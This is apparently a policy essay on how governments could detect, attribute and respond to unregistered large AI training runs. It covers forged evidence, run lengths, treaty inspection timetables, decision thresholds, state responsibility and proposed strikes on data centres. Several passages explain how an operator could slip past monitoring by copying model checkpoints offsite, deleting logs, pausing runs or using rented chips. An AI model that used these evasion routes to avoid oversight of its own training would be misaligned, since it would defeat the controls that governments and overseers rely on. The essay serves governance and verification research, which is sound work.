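**Planted evidence.** In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it pointed to North Korean hackers. Kaspersky's researchers then found that somebody had copied a block of identifying data from older North Korean software. They detected the forgery because the forger had overlooked a mismatch between that block and how the new program was built. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

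In the invented data hall, the possibility of forgery weakens the case against the tenant. Suppose the purchase records would exist in 10% of cases if the owner were the user, 40% if the tenant were, and 20% if the subtenant were, which gives the original ratio of 1:4:2. Suppose also that a guilty subtenant has a 25% chance of having planted such records to incriminate the tenant. The subtenant's figure then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%. The ratio becomes 1:4:4, and the tenant's probability after the purchase records falls from 74% to 65%.

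Investigators should therefore give more weight to evidence that would be expensive to fake. A forger can produce a false invoice for almost nothing, but would have to spend roughly as much as a real operator to create a year of genuine payments for electricity and staff. Step 4 of the procedure also helps, because searching for conflicting evidence is the most likely way to expose a forgery. Forgers may not need to deceive the investigators, however. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, points out that they can use false clues to undermine public confidence in an attribution, and so weaken the political will to respond. A government that has recorded rival explanations in advance is better prepared to answer those doubts.

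**A shared building.** Two tenants rent equal halves of a data hall, and a meter on the building's power supply detects training. The building permit, electricity account and thermal images all confirm that the site is large and busy. None of this evidence favours either tenant, so each item has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, and collecting more like it leaves the probabilities at 50% each. Investigators following the procedure can therefore name the facility operator with near certainty, but cannot name a provisional user. That is uncomfortable when time is short, but naming either tenant would carry a 50% chance of accusing the wrong company.

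Investigators may be able to tell the tenants apart by their hardware. If one of them has only 100 H100s, it could not have reached 10²⁴ FLOP alone in a 90-day run. If both have enough chips, investigators need records from inside the building, such as logs of which chips each tenant had reserved when the training rhythm began.

A company buys chips, starts a run and sells the chips to another firm 40 days later. The original invoice is genuine and its reliability grade hasn't changed, but it now names the wrong owner. If a company was 90% likely to own the chips when the run began, and one in five such clusters changes hands within 90 days, the chance that it still owns them after 90 days is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, even though nobody has found evidence against its ownership.

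Each finding therefore needs dates as well as a name. "Company A owned the chips until 10 March" can remain true after the sale, and may matter for deciding who answers for the first 40 days, but it is no reason to send an order to Company A in April. The user may or may not have changed with the sale. The buyer may have acquired the half-finished model along with the chips, or may be renting the chips to the same customer, who never stopped training.

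### The objection to numbers

A sceptic could object that a figure like 74% hides the fact that nobody knows whether the starting probability for the tenant should be 50% or 30%. British intelligence analysts express probabilities in words partly for this reason. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment explains that most judgements don't come from quantitative data, so percentages would make them seem too precise. Rid and Buchanan call attribution an art that no technical routine can fully calculate or quantify, and warn that mathematical abstraction can hide a lack of insight.

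The objection is right about the exact figures. If the starting probabilities had been 30%, 30% and 40%, the same evidence would have raised the tenant's probability to 52% after the purchase records and 77% after an independent second report, instead of 74% and 90%. The ratios are guesses too, and investigators of unregistered runs have almost no solved cases against which to check their estimates.

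An analyst who writes "probably the tenant" without giving numbers is still assuming something about how often main tenants use their own halls, and a colleague can't challenge that assumption without knowing what it is. Whether the two reports had a common source also made a difference of 16 percentage points in that example, which the words alone would have hidden.

A reasonable compromise is to calculate with numbers and report in bands. The investigators would repeat the calculation with each set of starting probabilities that a team member is willing to defend. With the two sets above and an independent second report, the probability that the tenant is the operator is between 77% and 90%. The finding would therefore be "likely to very likely", with the working figures in an annex. If the range were 30% to 90%, the investigators would not yet have grounds to name anyone.

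## How much time there is and how fast institutions can move

A government that thinks a tenant is 77% to 90% likely to be operating a run could probably become more confident by interviewing people for another week. Whether it has time to do that depends on how much of the run is left.

### How long a run takes

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the length of a run:

L = C ÷ (N × H × U),

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, H the speed of one chip and U the share of that speed the chips reach. The table takes H as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each H100-equivalent and U as 40%. A cluster of 100,000 then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second, and reaches 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

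| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |

The top row now matches existing sites. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and the Stargate site in Abilene about 1.0 million. A single run using all of either site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

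The shortest times are unrealistic. If a million chips train a small model together, each has so little to calculate between exchanges of data that it spends most of its time waiting, and U falls far below 40%. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on that many chips would therefore take longer than 42 minutes, but it would probably still finish before any government could react.

The other figures also depend on choices that an outsider can't see. The 29-day run on 100,000 chips would instead take 23 days at 50% utilisation and 39 days at 30%. Many chips work about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format as in the usual 16-bit one, so a developer who used 8-bit throughout at 50% utilisation would finish in 12 days. A developer who used 16-bit at 30% utilisation and kept half the chips for other work would need 77 days. A monitor who knew the exact number of chips could therefore still be wrong about the length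 of the run by a factor of six.

An operator can make a training run harder to detect by using a smaller cluster, but the run then takes longer, which gives a government more time to respond if somebody notices it.

### When stopping comes too late

The response window opens when somebody detects a run and closes when stopping it no longer prevents the result. Counting from the start of the run, a government succeeds only if

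time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time until stopping no longer helps.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings before a country has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, which is a stricter test than detecting a run before it ends. The paper examines ten ways of detecting violations but leaves government responses for later research.

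Stopping a training run may no longer help well before its last day, because developers save intermediate copies of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Resuming its training also requires running totals that the training software keeps for each parameter, which usually bring the total to roughly a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can move the model in two minutes and the full training state in about 13, and either would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

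Suppose a government cuts the power on day 20 of the 29-day run, after the operator has sent a full copy elsewhere. If the operator has another 100,000 chips, it loses little more than the time needed to set them up. If it has only 10,000, the remaining nine days of work will take about 89. A late stop can therefore delay the operator by months, but only if it has much less computing power elsewhere. Even without further training, the day-20 copy may already do much of what the finished model would have done, because training usually brings smaller improvements as it goes on.

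The window also depends on what a government wants to prevent. A run on 100,000 chips takes 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a government that mainly fears a model of that size has 29 days to act. If it wants no unregistered model above 10²⁵ FLOP to exist, it has only the 2.9 days the run takes to pass that threshold.

Until a run passes the legal threshold, a monitor has to argue that the operator intends to exceed it, unless the rules require earlier notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report those above 10²² FLOP before they start. A cluster of 1,000 chips passes the lower threshold in seven hours and the higher one in 29 days. After the first seven hours, a monitor could therefore cite the missing report as a violation without proving how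 large the operator meant the run to become.

Further training of an existing model shortens the window again, because most of the work is done before the monitor sees anything. The draft therefore sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for such training, and applies it to any further training of models from before the treaty as well. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has the same limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* of it. A cluster of 1,000 chips would reach this limit in 2.9 days instead of 29.

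### Inspections under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council's members vote within 12 hours to block it. According to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, then has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site. The two sides may spend another 72 hours negotiating where that edge is, but the state must allow some access inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Access can therefore come five days after the first notice, plus any time the team needed to assemble and travel.

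Declared chemical plants have a faster timetable. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before they enter can last at most three hours. An AI treaty could likewise set a faster timetable for registered data centres than for unknown ones.

The procedure also lets inspectors use monitoring instruments in a 50-metre-wide strip around the outside of the perimeter before they enter the site. A thermal camera there might show whether a data hall was running. Inspectors can log traffic leaving the site and inspect vehicles, within limits negotiated with the state, but they may not search people, or private cars leaving the site. These rules are much better suited to finding drums of chemicals than to finding a copied model.

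The inspected state can also cover computers and log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, though it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. At a data centre, the computers themselves are the evidence, and five days would give an operator time to pause the run, move the saved copies of the model and delete the logs. The pause would at least delay the model, so even a slow inspection would have some effect. An AI treaty that borrowed this timetable would need to forbid operators from deleting records once notice is given.

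No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, has instead used special missions to investigate suspected chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere. Nobody therefore knows whether a reluctant state would comply with the five-day limit.

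The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a slower procedure and is not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to implement it, gives an accused state 72 hours to explain itself. The governing council must decide within 96 hours of the request for an inspection, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. Those six days include the council's deliberation, during which the organisation starts preparing the inspection. A monitor of training runs could also save days by preparing while a decision is pending.

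Test-ban inspectors would be looking for traces of an explosion that had already happened, so they might lose some evidence in a six-day delay. The same delay matters more for a training run, which can keep growing while inspectors travel. The treaty does make attribution part of the inspectors' task, since they are to gather, as far as possible, facts that might help identify the violator. They would have up to 60 days for the inspection and could ask for another 70, a timetable much better suited to finding out who was responsible than to interrupting a run.

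### Access to nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency can get access faster. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that broadens its inspection rights, it must normally give a state at least 24 hours' notice. NNSA (2020), the American nuclear security agency, summarises the exception as two hours' notice if inspectors are already on the site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that the shorter notice applies to access sought in connection with certain other inspection work there. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the agency may give less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances.

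The two-hour rule works because inspectors already visit the site and the state has agreed to let them in, so it offers little help with a hidden building.

The agency also has timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon it should detect that a state has diverted nuclear material. The traditional goals are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. They are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The goals match those times only loosely, since the agency estimates just 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, but the same principle applies well to AI training runs.

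For AI, the counterpart is the length of the run. If a monitor checks a cluster at regular intervals, an operator can start a run just after one check and stay unnoticed until the next. The longest safe interval is therefore

run length − (time to attribute + time to decide + time to act).

If the last three steps take eight days and a cluster could finish a forbidden run in 29, the monitor has to check the cluster at least every 21 days. This assumes that each check catches any run in progress and that the operator cannot use a partly trained model. For a cluster that could finish in 2.9 days, no interval is short enough until the three steps become much faster. The monitor should therefore watch the largest clusters continuously and could visit some of the smaller ones monthly.

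### Draft AI treaties and the European Commission

The draft treaty on the book's website would give inspectors quicker access than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would create an international agency with a council of 15 states, a majority of which could approve a challenge inspection. The state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours of the call. During those hours, officials could watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that left, which would stop someone from carrying the copy out on a drive. They would still need a way to stop the operator from sending it over a network.

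Other parts of the draft are slower. A state questioned about its compliance would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. States would update their register of chip clusters every 90 days, so three consecutive 29-day runs could fit between updates. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the whole text as an illustration for experts to revise.

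Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a council consisting at first of only the United States and China would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously. Two governments can decide faster than 15, but either could block an inspection, and the site is quite likely to be in one of the two countries. The agreement describes the inspections as short-notice but does not give a number of hours. It also provides for both countries to run independent intelligence efforts, so a blocked inspection would not end the inquiry.

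In the European Union, the Commission can already demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a provider to take measures to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act doesn't expressly mention an order to halt training, though a risk-reduction measure might be interpreted to include one. The Act also doesn't fix the time for answering a request, so the Commission sets a deadline in each request.

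The Commission sent its first formal requests 22 or 27 days after it gained the power to fine these providers. Most of a 29-day run would have been completed in that time, before anyone had answered a question. The Commission was starting a new programme and had no particular run to stop, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the law's ordinary timetable is also slow. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, which is long enough for four complete runs of 2.9 days.

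### Which runs these procedures could catch

| Procedure | Who has to agree | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Nobody, unless three-quarters of the council object | Access within 108 hours of arrival, after at least 12 hours' notice | In force, never requested |
| Test-ban inspection | At least 30 council members | Arrival in the country within 6 days of the request | Treaty not in force |
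| IAEA access under the Additional Protocol | The agency itself | At least 24 hours' notice in most cases, or 2 at some sites | In use |
| Draft treaty on the book's website | A majority of 15 states | Access within 24 hours of the call | Proposal |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Described only as short-notice | Proposal |
| EU request for information | The Commission | Deadline set in each request | In use since August 2026 |

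A team that arrives six days after a request could reach a 29-day run with up to 23 days left, but would miss a 2.9-day run. Ten of the 16 combinations of cluster and run in the run-length table last longer than six days. Access within 24 hours would also reach the three 2.9-day runs, for a total of 13. The other three runs would finish within seven hours, too soon for any inspection that begins with a request to interrupt them.

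Those counts apply only if somebody makes the request as soon as the run begins. In practice, somebody must first detect the run and attribute it to an operator. If the six-day procedure starts on day 24 of a 29-day run, the inspectors arrive after the run has finished.

Runs divided among many buildings cause a different problem, because they may require more inspections than a treaty allows. The draft treaty on the book's website allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council raises the limit. Inspecting all of a single run spread over 30 rooms would exceed that limit. So would responding to the roughly 180 false alarms a year that 500 power meters might produce, if the meters were all in one country and each alarm led to an inspection. The test-ban treaty is stricter, since no state has to accept two inspections at the same time. An AI treaty would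 have to drop that rule, which makes sense for explosions because they are rare and happen in one place.

### What work done beforehand changes

A government can do much of the work before a run begins, because large sites take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity at 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in less than two years.

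The warning time is shorter than the wait for a full gigawatt, because companies switch on the first buildings while they are still working on the others. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about a tenth of a gigawatt. Epoch AI assumes that a site begins to operate 150 days after the builders finish the roof, the usual time for installing racks and networks, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, so an analyst who notices a finished roof has about five months to find out whose building it is. Anthropic took about a third of that time, 49 days, to name Alibaba after the first exchange it counted.

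During that time, a government could open a file on the site that lists the facility operator, the chip owner, and the known tenants, with a confidence grade for each. The file would also record who can cut the power, which court or ministry can order that, and whom to call at night. When an alarm came, investigators would only have to check what had changed and work out which tenant was responsible.

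The next table compares three levels of preparation. The 11 days for attribution come from the fastest solved case, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The four-day decision comes from the test-ban treaty, the five days for access from the chemical weapons convention, and the final 24 hours and two hours from the IAEA's notice periods. The one-day detection time comes from the simulated power meter, and the remaining figures are assumptions.

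| Step | Nothing prepared | File and access agreement ready | Inspectors already on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 1 day | 24 hours |
| Attribution | 11 days | 1 day | 6 hours |
| Decision | 4 days | 1 day | 6 hours |
| Action | 5 days | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Total | 27 days | 4 days | 38 hours |

Without preparation, the government finishes two days before the end of a 29-day run. If attribution took 49 days instead of 11, the total would be 65 days, and the run would have ended more than a month earlier. With a file and an access agreement, the government has 25 days left to check its evidence or correct a mistake. Only resident inspectors could interrupt a 2.9-day run, with a little over a day to spare.

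These totals somewhat overstate the time needed, because the steps can overlap. For example, inspectors can travel while analysts are still comparing tenants. But the totals leave out any delay after inspectors gain access to the building, when an operator might still refuse to stop.

Access agreements need upkeep, because procedures that nobody uses evidently decay. The chemical weapons convention obliges its 193 members to make standing arrangements for inspectors, but in May 2025, 51 of them had not designated a point of entry and 107 had provided no records on radio frequencies. By the OPCW's count, 20 had given no usable answer about visas. Only 94 had supplied a flight clearance number or explained how to get one quickly. The organisation warns that such gaps could seriously delay a challenge inspection. It also loses experienced inspectors because they can normally serve for only seven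 years, though its members have recently allowed it to rehire some of them. Regular exercises at data centres would be one way to find similar gaps in advance.

The files go out of date too. If one cluster in five changed hands every 90 days, a file not updated for a year would have about a 40% chance of still naming the right owner. The draft treaty on the book's website would require 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of chips, which would keep honest owners' files current between updates to the register.

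Keeping files on the largest sites looks feasible. At ten days of work per site each year, 1,000 files would occupy about 45 analysts, and there were probably not many more than 1,000 data centres above 10 MW in 2023. A government could not keep files on every building that might hold a smaller cluster.

Construction also gives no warning when an operator moves into an existing building. According to GlobeSt, a property news site, Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. Its power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. An increase that large would be hard to overlook, but a 1 MW conversion in an old office would show almost no outward sign. Someone watching only for cleared land would miss the start of both.

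Training runs on rented chips give the least warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory spending less than $30 million on computing power can rent it with practically no delay, whereas one that buys its chips waits about half a year. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $21 million. A user could therefore rent enough for a run at the European threshold without any new construction. The government might already have the landlord and the chip owner on file, but the user's name would appear only in the cloud company's records, and only once the user signed up.

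## What can be done before the operator is certain

A training run on rented chips can finish before investigators know who is operating it. The government then has to act on an uncertain identification or wait for better evidence. How sure it should be before acting depends on whether acting against the wrong operator would do more harm than acting too late.

### When acting beats waiting

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, W the cost of acting against an innocent party, and M the loss if a real violation goes ahead. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

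p > W ÷ (W + M).

Apart from the chip prices, the numbers in this example are invented. A tenant rents 10,000 H100s, and a government considers suspending its service for 48 hours. At $3 an hour for each chip, the idle time would cost $1.44 million, and disruption to customers would raise the total cost of a mistaken suspension to $5 million. If a missed violation would cost $100 million, the threshold for acting is 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. Destroying the chips by mistake would cost far more. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies prices 16 H100s at around $500,000, so 10,000 would cost about $312 million. Lost business might bring the total to $400 million, which would raise the threshold to 400 ÷ 500, or 80%.

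This version assumes that acting always prevents the loss. A suspension may fail because the operator has a copy of the model elsewhere, or because the 48 hours end before investigators learn anything. Multiplying M by the measure's chance of success corrects for this.

| Measure | Cost if the tenant is innocent | Chance of success | Expected loss prevented if guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
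| 48-hour suspension | $5 million | 25% | $25 million | 17% |
| Destroying the chips | $400 million | 80% | $80 million | 83% |

The suspension needs less certainty than destruction because an innocent tenant gets nearly everything back. It also gives investigators two days to improve their estimate, whereas after destruction, further findings can no longer help the tenant. A finding that the tenant is 77% to 90% likely to be the operator easily justifies the suspension, but the threshold for destruction falls within that range.

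Suspending a tenant now requires more certainty if the alternative is waiting a day than if it is never acting. Early in a long run, another day of inquiry may lower a suspension's chance of success only from 25% to 23%, which costs $2 million if the tenant is guilty. If that day would also clear an innocent tenant, suspending now is better than waiting only when the probability of guilt is above 5 ÷ (5 + 2), or 71%. Near the end of the run, this threshold falls back towards 17%.

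A government should compare each measure with the next mildest one that might work, not just with doing nothing. There is usually a milder option, and when M is very large, almost any measure looks better than doing nothing. If a missed violation would cost $10 billion, destroying the chips beats doing nothing at a probability of only 5%. But suppose that repeated suspensions would cost an innocent tenant $20 million and succeed 75% of the time. Compared with suspensions, destruction adds $380 million to the cost of a mistake and raises the chance of success by only five percentage points, worth $500 million. The probability needed to justify destruction over suspensions is therefore 380 ÷ 880, or 43%.

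The formula can also mislead a regulator who applies it to a stream of alarms. In the earlier example of 500 metered clusters, an alarm on a random day had a 30% chance of coming from a real run, because a run that nobody stopped kept setting off alarms for 90 days. If the regulator stops the run at the first true alarm, each year has only one true alarm and about 183 false ones, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. Suspending service after every alarm would cost innocent tenants about $915 million a year to prevent one violation worth $100 million, so a telephone call is a better first response.

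### A ladder of measures

Each measure depends on a different layer of the operator, so a government can often act on the layer it knows while it investigates the others. The table is a proposal based on the definitions of those layers.

| Step | What the government must know | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Somebody who can answer, usually the facility operator or chip owner | Little harm to the innocent, but a warning to the guilty |
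| Order to preserve logs | Who holds the records | Storage costs |
| Block on large outbound transfers | The facility operator or cloud company | Delayed work |
| Suspended cloud service | The account and the company that hosts it | Lost time and perhaps lost customers |
| Power cut | The building and who supplies its power | The same losses for every tenant |
| Inspection | The site and the state that can open it | Exposed secrets |
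| Fine or asset freeze | The user or controller, as a legal person | Damage to reputation, and money a government can repay |
| Measures against a state | The state legally responsible | Liability for the accuser |
| Force | Physically, only the location | Deaths, destroyed property, possibly war |

The preservation order should come before any questions to the customer, because questions warn the operator, who might delete the logs or send out a copy of the model. A cloud company can preserve records and block unusual transfers without telling the customer why. If the customer then gives a poor explanation or none, the government can suspend the account without knowing who is behind the shell company that opened it.

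A government that wants to query another privately needs someone there to receive the query. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to establish in September. The agreement includes no verification or enforcement, but either government could use the channel to ask about a suspicious run if both treated such runs as incidents.

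Cutting the power also works for the shared building where investigators could not tell two tenants apart. Suppose they are 90% sure that one of the two is training, and a 48-hour stop costs each innocent tenant $2.5 million. With the same 25% chance of success, stopping both prevents an expected loss of $22.5 million and costs innocent tenants an expected $2.75 million. Stopping one at random prevents only $11.25 million, at an expected cost of about $1.4 million. Stopping both is better, and the government need not accuse either tenant. However, at least one of them will be innocent, and the government will owe that tenant an apology and probably compensation.

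A regulator cannot issue a fine at this stage, because it has to address the fine to a legal person and defend it in court. A government can use force much earlier than it should, because a missile strike requires only the building's coordinates. But if the government doesn't know whose run the building contained, it cannot predict who will retaliate.

### When a state answers for a private operator

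Any measure against a foreign state raises the question of whether that state is responsible for what a company did. The main reference is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

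Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries and armed forces, to the state. If a defence ministry's laboratory trains a forbidden model, even against instructions, the state is responsible, provided the staff acted in their official capacity. An official who secretly trains a model for a private business would be acting as a private person.

A company normally acts for itself, but under Article 8 its conduct becomes the state's if it acts on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular conduct, so a state that directs a company's military contracts isn't automatically responsible for the company's training run.

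The International Court of Justice applied a strict test in 1986, when Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for abuses by the contra rebels. The court found that the United States had heavily subsidised and supported the rebels, but that Nicaragua also had to prove it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. Cheap electricity and state loans for a data centre would fall well short of effective control.

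State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. The International Law Commission describes a case in which an Iranian state oil company seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order it. Tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state when there was evidence that the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. An investigator would therefore look for evidence that the state used its ownership to direct the training run, such as a board minute or a ministry's letter.

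A state can also become responsible later under Article 11, by acknowledging private conduct and adopting it as its own. The standard example is Iran's decision in 1979 to keep American embassy staff hostage after students had seized them. A government that learned of a company's run, took over the data hall and continued the training would probably become responsible in a similar way. Praising the company would not alone be enough to make the government responsible.

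These rules make it hard to hold a state responsible for a run on the ground that it controlled the company, but a treaty can largely avoid the problem. Under the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, states promise not to permit forbidden runs by anyone in their jurisdiction. A state that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and if it doesn't, it has broken its own promise, regardless of who directed the company. A private query therefore also has a legal use, because a state that has received an address can no longer say it did not know.

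Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to forbidden AI research. They give the example of a company in one country that employs somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part under its authority, so none could excuse inaction by pointing to another.

### What international law requires first

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state broke an obligation first. Unfriendly acts, such as ending voluntary aid, break no obligation, so a state may take them at any time. No treaty yet limits training runs, so a large run does not in itself violate international law, and for now a worried government would mostly be limited to unfriendly acts. Refusing to sell chips would usually count as an unfriendly act, unless a trade agreement forbade it.

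If a treaty were in force, the injured state would have to demand that the responsible state comply, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate before taking them. The International Law Commission (2001) adds in its commentary that countermeasures must be proportionate, involve no force and be as reversible as possible. They may target only the responsible state, although companies elsewhere may lose business as a result. Their purpose is to restore compliance. Chatham House reports general agreement that they should not be used to punish, though the two purposes can be hard to tell apart in practice.

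Article 52 lets the injured state skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it has to act immediately to preserve its rights. The other limits still apply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members of an AI treaty access to shared computing clusters, and suspending a state's access might be one suitable measure. The coalition could restore access within minutes if the suspicion proved wrong.

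A state that takes countermeasures based on mistaken facts may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, and the International Law Commission makes no exception for an honest mistake. If an attribution is 90% likely to be correct, a state that takes countermeasures based on it therefore has a 10% chance of breaking the law. W should include this liability, which makes the threshold for countermeasures higher than the threshold for an unfriendly act with the same practical effect.

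It is also unclear who could act. Under the articles, only the injured state may take countermeasures, and the commission calls the practice of other states acting on the injured state's behalf controversial and embryonic. A forbidden training run may endanger everyone without injuring any particular state. An AI treaty would need to specify who may respond, which the articles allow because a treaty's special rules take precedence over them.

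### Protective actions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that goes much further. Article XII would allow a member state to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence in violation of its rules or is about to. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

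The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, identify the activities and equipment it is targeting, and commit to stopping once stated conditions are met. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The operation ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the operator verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has subsided. Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

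The public statement must identify equipment and activities but not an operator, so a state could bomb a data hall under Article XII without knowing who was using it. The article also sets no probability or confidence level for "credible evidence". In the version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, which removes the need to prove intent. A company that accidentally exceeded the limits by a few per cent would fall under the same presumption as a secret weapons programme, although the proportionality requirement should still protect it from a strike.

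Protective actions are reviewed only afterwards, too late to save the building. In the version by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections require unanimity. If findings about protective actions do too, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the version on the book's website, the council decides most matters by majority, which would make a critical finding easier. Neither version of Article XII mentions compensation for owners who turn out to be innocent.

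The drafters base these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree among themselves to accept such strikes, but a country outside the agreement would not have consented to them. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, show that states take such actions, but not that the actions were lawful. There was also no doubt in those cases about which state owned the sites.

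### Delay against haste

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues for early action on the grounds that a single project outside the agreement could cause human extinction. It also worries that states may leave the agreement and join the race to superintelligence if they doubt they can stop others from pursuing it, so hesitation over one run could lead to several more.

Anyone who accepts that estimate of the danger will set M so high that even a small probability justifies drastic steps. But W can be enormous too. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, and if the intelligence was wrong, as it was about Iraq, the war would have prevented nothing. Much of the disagreement about how certain a government must be is about the sizes of M and W, and more evidence about the operator won't settle it.

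*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not technical calculations. The negotiators also had other disputes, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

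Daley imagines a similar agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. Checking those declarations could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a laboratory organises its training. Fear of exposure leads each state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose still more. Better AI analysis can make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

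The argument probably applies more strongly to attribution than to detection, because identifying the user requires customer records, contracts and interviews, which contain many unrelated secrets. A public accusation may also expose the accuser's sources.

To avoid this cycle, Daley suggests designing each check to answer one question and to let the inspected side see what inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is conjecture that this approach could work against a hostile state. An investigator could similarly ask a cloud company only whether one account used more than a given number of chip-hours, and request the customer's name only if it did.

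Daley warns about intrusive monitoring, but he doesn't favour waiting. If a monitor detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, he writes, it has "information, not a warning". He wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process, and graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. He also wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. Agreeing beforehand makes it harder for opponents of action to demand more proof each time investigators meet the previous standard.

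### Limiting the harm of a wrong name

A second team can check the first investigators' conclusion. Suppose the first investigators are right 80% of the time when they name an operator, and the second team confirms 90% of the correct names and 30% of the wrong ones. Confirmed names are then right 92% of the time (0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06)). If the second team mostly trusts the first team's report and confirms 80% of the wrong names, the figure is only 82%. The second team should therefore see the original evidence, although this means showing secret sources to more people. Confirmation also takes time and rejects one correct name in ten, so it should come before destruction or a fine but can follow a suspension while the 48 hours are running.

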